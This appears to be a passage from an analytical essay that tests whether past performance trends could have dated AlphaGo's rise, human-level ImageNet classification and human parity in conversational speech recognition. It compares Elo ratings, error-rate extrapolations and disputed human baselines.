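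Brundage argued in March 2016 that comparing this version of AlphaGo with Crazy Stone mixed up what a small team could do with a modest computer and what a large team could do with a very big one. AlphaGo had a team of 15 to 20 people, while Facebook had one or two people working on Go. AlphaGo's largest version used 1,920 CPUs and 280 GPUs, and he could find no other current program that used more than about 36 CPUs. With a single GPU, AlphaGo was only slightly stronger than Crazy Stone and Zen. Adding hardware raised the same software from amateur to professional strength.

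He also pointed out that other programs had begun to improve quickly by adding neural networks. The clearest example was Facebook's darkforest. *Better Computer Go Player with Neural Network and Long-term Prediction* (Tian and Zhu, 2016) describes a first version that chose moves with a network alone. It went public on the Go server KGS on 31 August 2015 and held a grade between 1 kyu and 1 dan. Better training raised the network to 3 dan, and adding Monte Carlo tree search raised the program to 5 dan, within about six months. That version ran on 44 GPUs. A larger one, with 64, came third in a January 2016 tournament after a timing fault made it lose a game it was winning against Zen.

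Zen had improved too. The version that reached 7 dan in January 2016 used a neural network and ran on one server with 24 processor cores. Hideki Kato of the Zen team wrote, in a message quoted in *Go has fallen to computer domination?*, that this version beat the previous one in 80% of games, which corresponds to about 240 Elo points.

These two programs narrow the gap less than their rapid progress suggests. Darkforest rose four or five grades, but only to the level Crazy Stone and Zen had already reached. Zen raised the best grade by one. Adding that gain of 240 points to the older level of 1,900 gives 2,140, which is 1,000 points below the AlphaGo that beat Fan Hui three months earlier.

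### How many points did the hardware add?

Brundage's strongest evidence is the small lead of the one-GPU version. If that lead measures the method's contribution, the method added 280 points and the extra hardware 960. But adding a second GPU gained 557 points, five times as much as the next doubling. Forty search threads shared the single GPU, so they probably spent much of the two seconds allowed per move waiting for the networks. The two-GPU version already led by 840 points, and it didn't need a large laboratory's hardware. The version that played Fan Hui was only 250 points stronger than the eight-GPU version.

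Brundage suggested another way to separate the two, which is to test how strong Crazy Stone would have been on AlphaGo's cluster. Going from 36 CPUs to 1,202 is about five doublings. In 2008, doubling MoGo's computation gave it a 63% win rate against the original, a gain of about 92 Elo points. At that rate, five doublings would add some 470 points, which would leave Crazy Stone 770 points below AlphaGo.

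Some later programs gained more from computation. *ELF OpenGo* (2019), an open reimplementation of DeepMind's later program AlphaZero, gained about 200 points from each doubling of its search. Five doublings at that rate would add 1,000 points and close most of the gap. However, that program already had strong networks to guide its search. MoGo had none, and even on a supercomputer in 2008 it needed a nine-stone handicap to beat a professional.

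By these estimates, the extra playing hardware accounts for 250 to 470 of the 1,240 points, leaving 770 to 990 for everything else. As a rough check, AlphaGo with 64 GPUs was over 1,000 points stronger than Crazy Stone and Zen, while darkforest with 64 GPUs was about level with them. Darkforest had far fewer CPUs, but it also had no value network.

Later versions of AlphaGo support the same conclusion. The version that beat Lee used 48 of Google's own neural-network chips, and DeepMind rated it at 3,739. The version that beat Ke Jie used four chips of the same kind and was rated 4,858. Ratings from games between versions of one program tend to exaggerate differences, but hardware used during play cannot explain a gain of 1,100 points with a twelfth as many chips.

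The remaining 770 to 990 points combine the gain from ideas with the effects of a large team's work and the computing power used in training. DeepMind didn't vary either of the last two in these tests. Data probably gave AlphaGo less of an advantage. Brundage thought its collection of KGS games might have helped, but Tian and Zhu trained their network on about 170,000 publicly available games from the same server, using four GPUs for about two weeks.

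Hardware was also a poor basis for predicting the match with Lee. Brundage extended the relation between GPUs and rating from two seconds a move to five minutes and reached about 3,500, roughly Lee's strength. Rein Halbersma, a contributor to the forum discussion, had concluded from DeepMind's scaling tests that more hardware alone would not take AlphaGo past 3,200. The match did not settle who was right, because DeepMind had improved the networks in the meantime.

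### Was progress ten years ahead of the trend?

On the day of DeepMind's announcement, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who writes about the dangers of advanced AI, called AlphaGo "a break of at least one decade faster than trend" and credited the observation to DeepMind's paper. But the paper referred to what people had expected, probably Rémi Coulom's estimate of "maybe ten years", and not to the trend in past results.

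In a written discussion with Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, in September 2021, Yudkowsky now argued that AlphaGo contained little new technology but still broke the trend in playing strength. He said that people can always find earlier systems with most of the same parts, but that those systems may perform much worse. Darkforest fits this description, since by early 2016 it had a policy network and a tree search but was still about 1,000 points weaker than AlphaGo.

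Christiano replied that rapid progress had been possible because there had been "extremely little investment in playing better go". He estimated that programs had been improving by about one stone a year and that the best programs of 2012 played at amateur 4 to 5 dan. The version of AlphaGo that beat Fan Hui almost four years later was four to five stones stronger, and he attributed one of those stones to hardware. By these estimates, AlphaGo was close to the trend, and the best human players were only one or two stones stronger than it.

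Yudkowsky objected to measuring progress in stones. He said that Elo was the obvious scale, and that someone looking back could have picked stones because they made the progress look smooth. Christiano replied that he had treated a stone as a fixed number of Elo points, and he then repeated the calculation in Elo. He found that AlphaZero, which came two years after the Fan Hui match, was 3,200 points stronger than the programs of 2012. At 200 points a year, that was 16 years of progress in five, or 11 years ahead of the trend. He settled on about ten years after allowing for hardware and inflated ratings. The two men's estimates were therefore closer than their argument suggests, although Christiano's figure of a decade applied only to AlphaZero, not to the version that played Fan Hui.

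The table applies the same calculation to AlphaGo, using AI Impacts' measure of discontinuity. It starts from a rating of 1,900 in March 2015, when a program last beat a 9-dan professional with a four-stone handicap. It converts the rates from the handicap record into rating points at 230 points a stone.

| Earlier rate of progress | One machine, October 2015 (2,890) | Distributed, October 2015 (3,140) | Version that beat Lee, March 2016 (3,739) |
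|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 stones a year (2008–2011) | 3 years | 4 years | 6 years |
| 200 Elo points a year (Christiano) | 4 years | 6 years | 8 years |
| 0.8 stones a year (2008–2015) | 5 years | 6 years | 9 years |
| 0.55 stones a year (2011–2015) | 7 years | 9 years | 14 years |

The rating of 3,739 is consistent with the result against Lee. Lee was rated around 3,500, and a 4–1 score corresponds to a lead of about 240 points, though five games are a small sample.

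AlphaGo was ahead of the trend in all twelve cases, but by a decade or more only in the one that pairs the slowest rate with the strongest version. Programs had first reached the four-stone level in March 2012, and measuring from then takes three years off every figure. The AlphaGo of October 2015 would then be about three years ahead at Christiano's rate, which is why he could describe it as roughly on schedule. His calculation treats the stall after 2012 as lost time that AlphaGo made up. A forecaster in 2015 could not have known that this would happen, and extending the flat line of 2012–2015 would have implied that programs would never reach AlphaGo's level.

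The two accounts are compatible. Low investment explains why so much progress was available, and Yudkowsky's point about precursors explains why nobody could predict it from the trend. But Christiano thought large jumps were rare in fields where many people already invest heavily, while Yudkowsky expected them there too. They later recorded forecasts about the Mathematical Olympiad.

### What could an outsider have known in mid-2015?

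Several signs of DeepMind's interest in Go were public. A timeline from the University of Alberta lists Google's purchase of the company in 2014, reportedly for over $500 million, and a December 2014 DeepMind paper on predicting Go moves with neural networks. Researchers in Edinburgh published similar work two months later. David Silver and Aja Huang, who wrote the DeepMind paper with two others, had long experience with computer Go.

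The published results were promising but did not suggest that a champion-level program was near. According to Tian and Zhu, the 2014 network won 97% of its games against GNU Go, a weak program. Against Pachi, a stronger open-source program, it won 47% when Pachi was limited to 10,000 trial games per move and 11% when the limit was 100,000. Facebook's program was not yet public, and DeepMind kept the Fan Hui match secret until January 2016.

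A well-informed outsider could therefore have known that a rich laboratory was working on Go and reasoned, as some game-AI specialists recalled doing, that a serious effort would speed up progress. But the schedule and the size of the team and its computing cluster were not public. A sensible forecaster would have put more weight on early dates without ruling out late ones.

A performance trend reflects the investment of the years in which people measured it. Extending the line assumes that money, staff and computing power will keep growing as they did before. Suppose that each doubling of computing power adds s rating points, that the trend gains r points a year, and that a newcomer arrives with k times the usual computing power. The crossing date then moves forward by

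s × log₂(k) / r years

A forecaster who had somehow known about DeepMind's cluster in mid-2015 could have adjusted the Go forecast for it. At 92 points per doubling, a 33-fold increase in computing power was worth 3.7 years of progress at the recent rate of 0.55 stones, or about 126 points, a year. The 2011–2015 handicap record implied a date of 2021–2023. Moving that 3.7 years earlier gives late 2017 to late 2019, still one and a half to three and a half years after the match with Lee.

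Chess shows the effect of losing an investor. After IBM retired Deep Blue, programs on ordinary computers did not draw a match with a world champion until 2002.

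## Could ImageNet error rates have dated human-level image classification?

The record of progress is more consistent for image classifiers than for Go programs because research teams ran them on the same task every year. The ImageNet contest began in 2010. Its organisers gave each team about 1.2 million labelled photographs in 1,000 categories, including cowboy boots and about 120 breeds of dog, and tested the teams' systems on new photographs. Each photograph had one official label, and a system had five guesses at it.

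| Year | Winner | Top-5 error | Fall since the previous year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | NEC | 28.2% | – |
| 2011 | Xerox | 25.8% | 9% |
| 2012 | AlexNet | 16.4% | 36% |
| 2013 | Clarifai | 11.7% | 29% |
| 2014 | GoogLeNet | 6.7% | 43% |
| 2015 | ResNet | 3.57% | 47% |

The error rates up to 2014 come from the organisers' account, *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*, and the 2015 figure comes from *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026). The organisers changed 321 of the categories in 2011 and 90 in 2012, then left the data unchanged. They considered all the years comparable because the size of the task had stayed the same. Chance had little effect on the scores because the test set was so large. The 2014 winner's error rate, for example, has a 99.9% confidence interval of 6.40% to 6.92%.

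### What date did the errors imply?

The human baseline in this backtest is 5.1%. Andrej Karpathy, a researcher in the Stanford group that ran the contest, measured it on himself in 2014. Between 2010 and 2011 the winning error fell at a proportional rate of r = ln(28.2/25.8) = 0.089 a year. At that rate it would have reached the baseline in

t* = 2011 + ln(25.8/5.1)/0.089 = 2029

The table shows the same calculation for later contests and adds two other curves, which are straight lines through the error rates and through their reciprocals (the number of photographs a system labels per mistake). Each contest counts as a whole year, so the dates may be up to a year too early.

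| Contests used | Straight line | Constant proportional decline | Straight line through reciprocals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010–2011 | 2020 | 2029 | 2059 |
| 2010–2012 | 2014 | 2016 | 2023 |
| 2010–2013 | 2014 | 2016 | 2020 |
| 2012–2014 | 2014 | 2015 | 2015 |

A forecaster with the 2011 data could have reached any date from 2020 to 2059, depending on the curve they chose. Two data points are too few to show which curve is right, and AI Impacts' *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition* calls the shape of the early trend "entirely ambiguous". Even the 2029 date rests on a fall in error of only 2.4 percentage points. If the new categories made the 2011 test harder and added one percentage point to the error, the corrected date would be 2023, but if they made it easier and removed one point, the date would be 2044.

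By 2014 the three curves gave crossing dates within about a year of each other. The curve that assumed a constant proportional decline in error reached the human baseline of 5.1% in early spring 2015, seven months after that year's results came out in late August. A machine passed the baseline in February 2015. The estimate was very close, but the best system in 2014 was already only 1.6 percentage points from the baseline.

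### Why did one entry move the date by thirteen years?

The winners of 2010 and 2011 turned each photograph into measurements that people had designed, such as descriptions of local edges and textures, and then trained a fairly simple classifier on those measurements. AlexNet, which Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton entered from the University of Toronto, learned from the raw pixels what to measure. It was a convolutional neural network, a type that applies the same small filters all over a photograph and passes the results through further layers. It had 60 million adjustable weights, and the team trained it on graphics processors.

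AlexNet's result moved the forecast date from 2029 to 2016. It brought the best error closer to the baseline, which at the old rate would have moved the date to 2025. It also tripled the average rate of decline, from 0.089 to 0.271 a year, which moved the date to 2016. The forecast was so unstable because the earlier rate was close to zero.

Without AlexNet, a single entry by three people, a forecaster at the end of 2012 would have been more pessimistic than the year before. The best of the other teams, from the University of Tokyo, had an error of 26.2%, slightly above the 25.8% with which Xerox had won in 2011. Xerox's error rose to 27.1%, perhaps partly because of the new categories. If error had kept falling at the same proportional rate as between NEC's 28.2% in 2010 and Tokyo's 26.2% in 2012, it would have reached the human baseline in the mid-2050s, about forty years later than the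 forecast with AlexNet included.

AI Impacts measured AlexNet's jump as equal to three, four or six years of earlier progress, depending on the curve used. All three figures are below its ten-year threshold for a discontinuity. The proportional curve gives four years, but the forecast moved by thirteen years because it was also based on the faster average rate continuing.

Progress became even faster, partly because many more people joined in. In 2013, 24 teams entered the contest, most of them using convolutional networks, compared with 21 in the previous three years combined. In 2014, 36 teams entered.

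Few researchers seem to have expected this. Fei-Fei Li, who led the creation of ImageNet, said in an interview quoted in Understanding AI's *Why the deep learning boom caught almost everyone by surprise* that before ImageNet "people did not believe in data". She said this in hindsight, but ImageNet did receive little attention in its first couple of years.

### Where the 5.1% came from

The contest had no published human score until September 2014, so a forecaster in 2011 had no human error rate to compare with the trend. Human error could not be assumed to be zero just because people had supplied the labels. Karpathy (2014), in *What I learned from competing against a ConvNet on ImageNet*, explains that those people had answered an easier question. The organisers searched the internet for a category such as "Border terrier" and asked crowdworkers whether each photograph showed one, whereas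 a contestant had to choose among 1,000 categories.

Karpathy built a web page that showed a test photograph beside the full list of categories, with 13 example photographs for each. He grouped related categories and let the user search the list. He considered hiring crowdworkers and then students, but the task proved too hard for people without long practice. He used GoogLeNet's predictions to cut the list to about 100 categories for colleagues who had worked on the contest, but even they overlooked categories and had error rates of up to 13–15%.

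In the end he trained himself on 500 photographs and labelled 1,500 from the test set, at about one a minute. His error rate was 5.1%, while GoogLeNet's on the same photographs was 6.8%. Another labeller practised on 100 photographs, labelled 258 and had an error rate of 12.0%. The second labeller made almost half of those mistakes because they had not noticed that the correct category was on the list.

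The organisers' paper sorts the mistakes that GoogLeNet and Karpathy made on the 1,500 photographs Karpathy labelled by cause. The table gives each main cause's share of GoogLeNet's mistakes and of Karpathy's.

| Cause | GoogLeNet | Karpathy |
|---|---|---|
| Several objects in the photograph | 24% | 16% |
| Very small or thin object | 21% | none |
| Photo filter that distorts colour or contrast | 13% | none |
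| Toy, drawing, statue or other likeness | 6% | none |
| Similar breeds or species | 7% | 37% |
| Category overlooked | – | 24% |
| Too few examples to learn the category | – | 5% |

Karpathy made most of his mistakes because he lacked knowledge he could have acquired. If he had overlooked no categories, his error would have been about 3.9%, and no contest winner got below that until ResNet in 2015. In a February 2015 update to his post, he wrote that human accuracy "is not a point" but a curve, on which people make fewer mistakes with more effort and expertise. He thought a group of very dedicated experts might reach an error of 3%, and gave 2% as an optimistic limit.

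People with no training are at the other end of the curve. Five of them tried Karpathy's web page for AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020) and scored between 74% and 89%, with a median of 81%. The table applies the constant proportional decline to each of these possible baselines.

| Human baseline | Error | Forecast from 2010–2011 | Forecast from 2010–2012 | When machines got below it |
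|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median of five untrained people | 19% | 2014 | already passed | 2012 |
| Labeller with brief training | 12.0% | 2020 | 2013 | 2013 |
| Karpathy | 5.1% | 2029 | 2016 | February 2015 |
| Group of experts (Karpathy's guess) | 3% | 2035 | 2018 | by 2017 |
| Optimistic limit (Karpathy's guess) | 2% | 2040 | 2020 | not by 2017 |

SENet, the last winner in the table's period, had an error of 2.25% in 2017. Machines had reached human level by 2012 or still had not reached it in 2017, depending on which people set the standard. In 2011, the choice of human baseline would have changed the forecast by 26 years. After AlexNet, it still changed the forecast by seven or eight years, and nobody had yet measured any of these baselines.

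### What did people predict at the time?

The clearest forecast of the period concerned CIFAR-10, a smaller test made up of tiny photographs in ten categories, such as birds, cats and dogs. In the blog post *Lessons learned from manually classifying CIFAR-10* (2011), Karpathy reported labelling 400 of them and getting about 94% right. The best program at the time scored about 80%. He thought it would be hard for machines to exceed 80%, though they might reach 85–90%. The 50,000 training photographs seemed to him too few to show everything in the test.

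By September 2014 the best networks scored about 92%. In 2015 he added a note to the post saying that the record was now 95% and that his prediction had been "way off". Machines had passed his score in about four years, although he had expected them to level off below it.

Karpathy had a human baseline, which ImageNet forecasters lacked, but he based his forecast on what he thought existing methods could do with the available data rather than extrapolating a trend towards that baseline. Robert Hyatt had judged the chess programs of 1993 in much the same way. Karpathy acknowledged that he might be wrong about the lack of training data, but the top of his predicted range was only ten points above the record at the time.

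Parikh and Zitnick (2010) also compared people with machines on several older image collections. Machines came close to people on simple collections, such as outdoor scenes, but were far behind on newer, more realistic ones. Because a comparison like this measures the gap at only one time, it can't show how fast the gap is closing.

There seems to be no surviving forecast from before September 2014 of the year when machines would match people on ImageNet. The closest is a prediction in the organisers' paper of that month that people would soon outperform the best systems "only by use of significant effort, expertise, and time". It was right but gave no year. Karpathy, who contributed that part of the paper, was "astonished" five months later when several systems beat his score.

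### The crossing in February 2015

In 2015, *Delving Deep into Rectifiers* reported a top-5 error of 4.94%, which was below the human figure. *Introduction to Computer Vision* says ResNet was the first to beat that figure, but ResNet won its contest later that year.

The machine's error rate was only 0.16 percentage points below Karpathy's. He labelled just 1,500 photographs, so his 5.1% has a standard error of about 0.6 points, which is too large to conclude that the machine was better. His true error rate probably lay between 4.0% and 6.2%. The 2012–2014 trend crosses that range between autumn 2014 and autumn 2015, so the uncertainty moves the forecast by only about a year. In 2011, when the trend was nearly flat, the same uncertainty would have moved it by about five years.

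The Microsoft researchers warned in their paper that their result on one dataset did not mean that machine vision was better than human vision in general. Their system missed 49% of letter openers, even with five guesses per image.

### A harder comparison in 2020

Top-5 scoring can hide confusion between similar categories. Shankar, Roelofs and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet*, point out that ImageNet has five kinds of turtle, so anyone who recognises a turtle can name all five and be marked correct. Scoring a single guess against the official label can mark a correct answer wrong. A photograph of a desk may also show a laptop and a mouse, but only one of the three counts. Shankar and colleagues found more than one correct label for 18.2% of the photographs they reviewed, so they allowed one guess and accepted any label that fitted the photograph.

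Five of the researchers trained for about two months, wrote a guide to 431 of the categories and could consult 100 example photographs of every category. Each then labelled 2,000 photographs, half from ImageNet's original validation set and half from ImageNetV2, a newer collection made by closely following the original procedure.

| | Correct on original photographs | Correct on new photographs |
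|---|---|---|
| Five trained labellers | 91.9–97.3% | 91.1–96.7% |
| Best model | 95.5% | 89.6% |
| ResNet-50, a 2015 design | 84.2% | 75.7% |

The labellers did three to nine points better than the systems of early 2015. On the original photographs, the best model of 2020 was still 1.8 points behind the best labeller, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.037). By this standard, machines reached human level in 2020 at the earliest.

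On the new photographs, even the least accurate labeller beat that model. People's accuracy changed by less than one point between the two collections, while the models lost between five and eight points. The models had evidently adapted to features of the original collection that people didn't depend on. The models also had more trouble than people with inanimate objects. On the 590 object categories in the original set, the best labeller got over 99% right and the best model 95%. People made most of their mistakes on animals.

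The test may have favoured the people somewhat. Three of the five had previously reviewed labels for the same photographs, though they then avoided the photographs for six months. The other two had never seen the photographs and still scored slightly higher than the best model. The labellers also decided among themselves which answers counted as correct. To limit bias, they could not look up their own answers during this review and judged model answers alongside human ones. In any case, a person who trains for two months is a much higher standard than an ordinary viewer, or even than Karpathy after 500 photographs.

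### How good were the labels?

All the contest scores measure agreement with the official labels. In 2014 the organisers found about five wrong labels among Karpathy's 1,500 photographs, or 0.3%. Later reviews suggested a much larger problem. *From ImageNet to Image Classification* (2020) reports that for nearly 40% of photographs, annotators chose another label at least as often as the official one. *Are we done with ImageNet?* (2020) kept the official label wherever all its models agreed with it, which still left 24,889 of the 50,000 validation photographs for human raters. *When does dough become a bagel?* (2022) used expert reviewers and merged categories that overlapped.

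For the most extensive review so far, *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (August 2026), Volkov, Kisel and colleagues had seven trained annotators relabel the validation set. They found that about 12% of the original labels were wrong and that a third of the photographs showed objects from several categories. Another 3.8% showed nothing from any of the 1,000 categories.

That 3.8% casts doubt on the contest's lowest error rates. If the test photographs resemble the validation photographs, a similar share of them have wrong labels, and a system that named only what was visible would be marked wrong on most of those. The winners of 2015 and 2017 had error rates of 3.57% and 2.25%, so they must have matched some wrong labels. This is easier with five guesses per photograph. A network can also learn from the training photographs which mistakes are common in the labels, such as two kinds of snake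 that are often swapped.

In *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers*, Kisel, Volkov and colleagues (2026) relabelled 625 categories and found signs of such learning. EVA-02, a network trained on ImageNet's own labels, scored about 90% on both the old and new labels, while GPT-4o, a general-purpose model from 2024, rose from 76.4% to 82.4%. On photographs whose single correct label differed from the official one, GPT-4o got 38% right and EVA-02 got 27%. The researchers could not test the newer GPT-5 because of technical problems, so these results do not cover the best current systems.

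Researchers still report ImageNet scores, though many now allow for errors in the labels. *Image Recognition with Vision and Language Embeddings of VLMs* (2025) cites an estimate that around 20% of the labels have some problem, and gives results for a cleaner subset containing 73% of the validation photographs. Collections of especially difficult photographs can have a larger share of wrong labels, because a wrong label makes a photograph look difficult. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) estimates that about 36% of the photographs in one such collection, ImageNet-Hard, have a wrong label.

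The five labellers from 2020 still seem to provide the most careful human baseline, and there appears to be no human score yet on the 2026 labels. Such a score would be hard to interpret because those labels no longer come from people alone. When Kisel and colleagues asked annotators to recheck difficult photographs where GPT-4o's label differed from theirs, they adopted its label or added it to their own in about half the cases.

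## Could word error rates have dated human parity in speech recognition?

Speech researchers also shared a test, using the same recordings from 2000 until well after Microsoft claimed parity with human transcribers in 2016. The recordings are ordinary telephone calls, which are much harder to transcribe than careful speech. In the summer of 1996, according to *Learning string edit distance*, the same technology had a word error rate (WER) below 5% on text read aloud but above 45% on Switchboard, a large collection of American telephone conversations.

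In Switchboard calls, two strangers discuss a set topic. In CallHome, a second collection, friends and relatives talk about whatever they like, usually more casually. For a test in 2000, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) used calls with 40 main speakers from each collection. The Switchboard part lasts 2.1 hours and contains about 21,400 words, and the CallHome part lasts 1.6 hours and contains about 21,600 words. Researchers report error rates for the two parts separately.

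### Progress from 1995 to 2017

*The IBM 2015 English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition System* (Saon, Kuo and colleagues, 2015) lists the main results of the first twenty years. The table extends that list to 2017 and separates results on the 2000 test from those on other recordings.

| Date | Team | 2000 test, Switchboard | 2000 test, CallHome | Another test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1995 | IBM | – | – | 43% |
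| 2000 | Cambridge University | 19.3% | – | – |
| 2004 | IBM | – | – | 15.2% |
| 2014 | IBM | 10.4% | – | – |
| May 2015 | IBM | 8.0% | 14.1% | – |
| 2016 | IBM | 6.6% | 12.2% | – |
| September 2016 | Microsoft | 6.2% | – | – |
| October 2016 | Microsoft | 5.8% | 11.0% | – |
| March 2017 | IBM | 5.5% | 10.3% | – |
| August 2017 | Microsoft | 5.1% | – | – |

The earliest figures are rough. A 1995 paper quoted in Language Log's *Human parity in conversational speech recognition* (2016) reported recent error rates near 70% and its own near 50%. The 1996 figure of more than 45% is higher than IBM's 43% from 1995, probably because the teams tested on different calls.

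The 2004 result also comes from different calls, which may make progress in the early 2000s look slower than it was. In 2017 IBM tested one of its newer neural networks on both sets of calls. The network's error rate was 7.2% on the Switchboard part of the 2000 test and 10.1% on the 2004 set, 1.4 times as high. At that ratio, the 2004 result of 15.2% is equivalent to about 11% on the 2000 test, hardly worse than IBM's 2014 result. The ratio may have been smaller for older systems, so the equivalent could be anywhere from 11% to 15%.

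Two parts of a speech recogniser changed after 2010. The acoustic model estimates which sounds a speaker made, and the language model estimates which words are likely to follow one another. A system needs both because "recognize speech" can sound like "wreck a nice beach". Older acoustic models used statistical summaries of how each sound varies. Frank Seide and colleagues showed that deep neural networks did significantly better on telephone calls (Stolcke and Droppo, 2017, *Comparing Human and Machine Errors in Conversational Speech Transcription*). IBM's researchers date the switch to neural networks from the group's 2011 work. By 2015 several teams could reach word error rates of 12–14% with much simpler systems than the winner of 2004.

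No single speech recognition system caused a jump like AlexNet's in image classification. *The Microsoft 2016 Conversational Speech Recognition System* (Xiong, Droppo and colleagues, 2016) reported a word error rate of 6.9% for the best single system and 6.2% for a combination of several. A month later, the Microsoft system that matched human transcribers combined many acoustic networks with neural language models. Its error rate was 5.8%, compared with 7.3% for the same combination with an older type of language model.

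### How the human baseline changed

For almost twenty years, the usual figure for human error was about 4%, from Richard Lippmann's 1997 comparison of people and machines. Xiong and colleagues traced the figure to a "personal communication" but could not find its source. A better-documented measurement used calls from a 2003 test, on which very careful transcribers disagreed on 4.1% to 4.5% of words. Transcribers using a quicker method disagreed on 9.6%.

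To measure how well professionals did in their normal work, Microsoft added the 2000 test to the weekly batch it sent to a transcription company, without telling the transcribers that it was special. One person typed each transcript, and another listened again and corrected it. They heard the same short segments as the machine, from one side of the call at a time. Their word error rate was 5.9% on Switchboard and 11.3% on CallHome.

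IBM thought 5.9% was rather high and arranged a more careful measurement with Appen, another transcription company. Three experienced transcribers studied the conventions of the official transcripts and listened to the calls three or four times. A fourth then checked all their work. The table compares both groups of transcribers with the machines.

| Transcriber | Switchboard | CallHome |
|---|---|---|
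| Microsoft's professionals | 5.9% | 11.3% |
| IBM's three transcribers before checking | 5.3–6.1% | 6.9–8.7% |
| IBM's three transcribers after checking | 5.1–5.6% | 6.8–7.8% |
| Microsoft's machine, October 2016 | 5.8% | 11.0% |
| IBM's machine, March 2017 | 5.5% | 10.3% |
| Microsoft's machine, August 2017 | 5.1% | – |

IBM used the best checked transcripts, with error rates of 5.1% and 6.8%, as its human baseline. This baseline is demanding because IBM chose the best transcriber by their score on the test itself. Before checking, the three transcribers averaged 5.7% on Switchboard. IBM's machine did better than that average, but IBM concluded that machines had not yet reached parity.

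On CallHome, all three of IBM's transcribers beat both machines by a wide margin, even before their transcripts were checked. They did better than Microsoft's professionals mainly because they left out fewer words. Microsoft's transcribers omitted "I" 73 times and "and" 59 times, while IBM's best transcriber omitted them 20 and 18 times. Stolcke and Droppo suggest that IBM's transcribers did better because they could hear the whole conversation and get used to the speakers. IBM's paper, *English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition by Humans and Machines*, called parity on CallHome "a distant dream".

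In August 2017 Microsoft accepted IBM's harder Switchboard baseline and announced that its system had reached it. *The Microsoft 2017 Conversational Speech Recognition System* (Xiong, Wu and colleagues, 2017) reported a word error rate of 5.1%. Depending on the baseline, machines reached human level on Switchboard in October 2016 or August 2017.

Speech recognition systems had still not reached Lippmann's 4% when *Toward Zero Oracle Word Error Rate on the Switchboard Benchmark* (2022) gave 4.3% as the best published result. That is about the rate at which very careful transcribers disagreed on the 2003 calls. According to *Disfluencies and Human Speech Transcription Errors* (2019), 95% of such disagreements are judgment calls about contractions, hesitations and rapid or unclear speech. An error rate of 4% may therefore be close to the lowest measurable on this kind of recording.

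### What dates did the errors imply?

Like the ImageNet calculation, the backtest assumes that the word error rate keeps falling by the same proportion each year. Each row uses only the first and last results of its period. The backtest dates the 1995, 2000 and 2004 results by whole year, and IBM's 2014 and 2015 results to May of each year.

| Forecast made in | Period used | Yearly fall in error | Reaches 5.9% | Reaches 5.1% | Reaches 4% |
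|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 1995–2000 | 15% | 2007.4 | 2008.3 | 2009.8 |
| 2010 | 2000–2004 | 6% | 2019.9 | 2022.3 | 2026.4 |
| 2010 | 2000–2010, with no progress after 2004 | 2% | 2049.6 | 2055.7 | 2065.9 |
| 2015 | 1995–2015 | 8% | 2019.1 | 2020.9 | 2023.8 |
| 2015 | 2000–2015 | 6% | 2020.7 | 2023.3 | 2027.5 |
| 2015 | 2014–2015 | 23% | 2016.6 | 2017.1 | 2018.0 |
| What happened | – | – | 2016.8 | 2017.6 | not by 2022 |

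A forecaster in 2000 would have expected human-level speech recognition about nine years before it arrived, because they would have assumed that the rapid progress of the late 1990s would last. Starting the trend line at 50% in 1995, instead of 43%, gives dates only about a year earlier.

The dates for 2010 are much less reliable. The first forecast for that year mixes results from two test sets. If 15.2% on the 2004 calls corresponds to about 11% on the 2000 test, errors fell by 13% a year between 2000 and 2004, and the trend line reaches all three human baselines between 2008 and 2011. The forecaster could have noticed by 2010 that nobody had reported error rates that low, but would not have known whether progress had stopped or people had stopped measuring it. Depending on which was true, the date could be anywhere from the near future to the 2060s.

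A forecaster in 2015 who extrapolated from the most recent year of progress would have dated both 5.9% and 5.1% to within about half a year of the actual results. But that forecast would have relied on two results from the same company. Extrapolating from the two longer periods, which look safer, would have given dates at least two years too late for 5.9% and three years too late for 5.1%.

The effect of the human baseline depends on the rate of progress. If errors fall by a proportion f each year, the time needed to go from 5.9% to 4% is

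ln(5.9/4) / −ln(1 − f)

This is about 1.4 years if errors fall by 25% a year and 7.6 years if they fall by 5%. In 2015 a forecaster could almost ignore the dispute over human performance if they trusted the latest rate, but not if they used the average since 2000. Either way, the only baseline available then was Lippmann's 4%, as the other two appeared in October 2016 and March 2017.

### Forecasts from past errors and training data

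In *Speech and language processing* (2003), the computational linguist Kenneth Church asked whether the past could predict the future of his field. He compared the steady progress in speech technology with Moore's law, the regular doubling of computer performance, but warned that major changes can upset such trends. In *Speech and Language Processing* (2004), he put the decline in speech recognition errors at a factor of ten per decade.

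That rate is a fall of 21% a year. Starting from IBM's 15.2% in 2004, the error would have reached 5.9% in 2008 and 4% in late 2009. On the Switchboard part of the 2000 test, the error actually fell from 19.3% to 5.8% in sixteen and a half years, or by a factor of about two per decade. Church's rate may have suited easier speech, such as read text, better than telephone calls. His warning about upsets proved sound, but such a warning doesn't help to date human parity.

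Roger Moore, a British speech researcher, plotted error against the logarithm of hours of training data instead of against years. His 2003 paper, *A Comparison of the Data Requirements of Automatic Speech Recognition Systems*, used published results for broadcast news. The points lay close to a straight line, so each tenfold increase in data cut the error by about the same number of percentage points.

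In one series, increasing the training data from 33 to 123 hours reduced the error from 20.7% to 18.0%, or 4.7 points for every tenfold increase in data. At that rate, getting from 18.0% to zero would take 3.8 more tenfold increases, for a total of about 800,000 hours. Moore estimated that an error near zero would take 600,000 to 800,000 hours based on one study and 3 to 10 million based on another. By his estimate, a ten-year-old has heard only about 10,000 hours of speech, and a machine with that much data would still get 10% to 20% of words wrong.

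Moore overstated the requirement by aiming for an error near zero, since people make errors too. With a baseline of 4%, the calculation above gives about 110,000 hours. But Microsoft's 2016 system needed only about 2,000 hours, from collections released between 1997 and 2005, to match its professional transcribers on Switchboard. The error rate had fallen by more than half while the amount of transcribed telephone speech that researchers used hardly grew. A forecaster who extrapolated from the growth in training data would have missed this progress.

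However, Moore concluded that researchers needed "a change in approach" that would get more out of each hour of data, not that parity was impossible. Neural networks provided such a change. Tüske, Saon and Kingsbury's *On the limit of English conversational speech recognition* (2021) reported a word error rate of 5.0% on Switchboard with just 300 hours of training speech. Moore's extrapolation was therefore a reasonable estimate for the methods of 2003, but he could not estimate when better ones would arrive.

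### Five surveys of speech researchers

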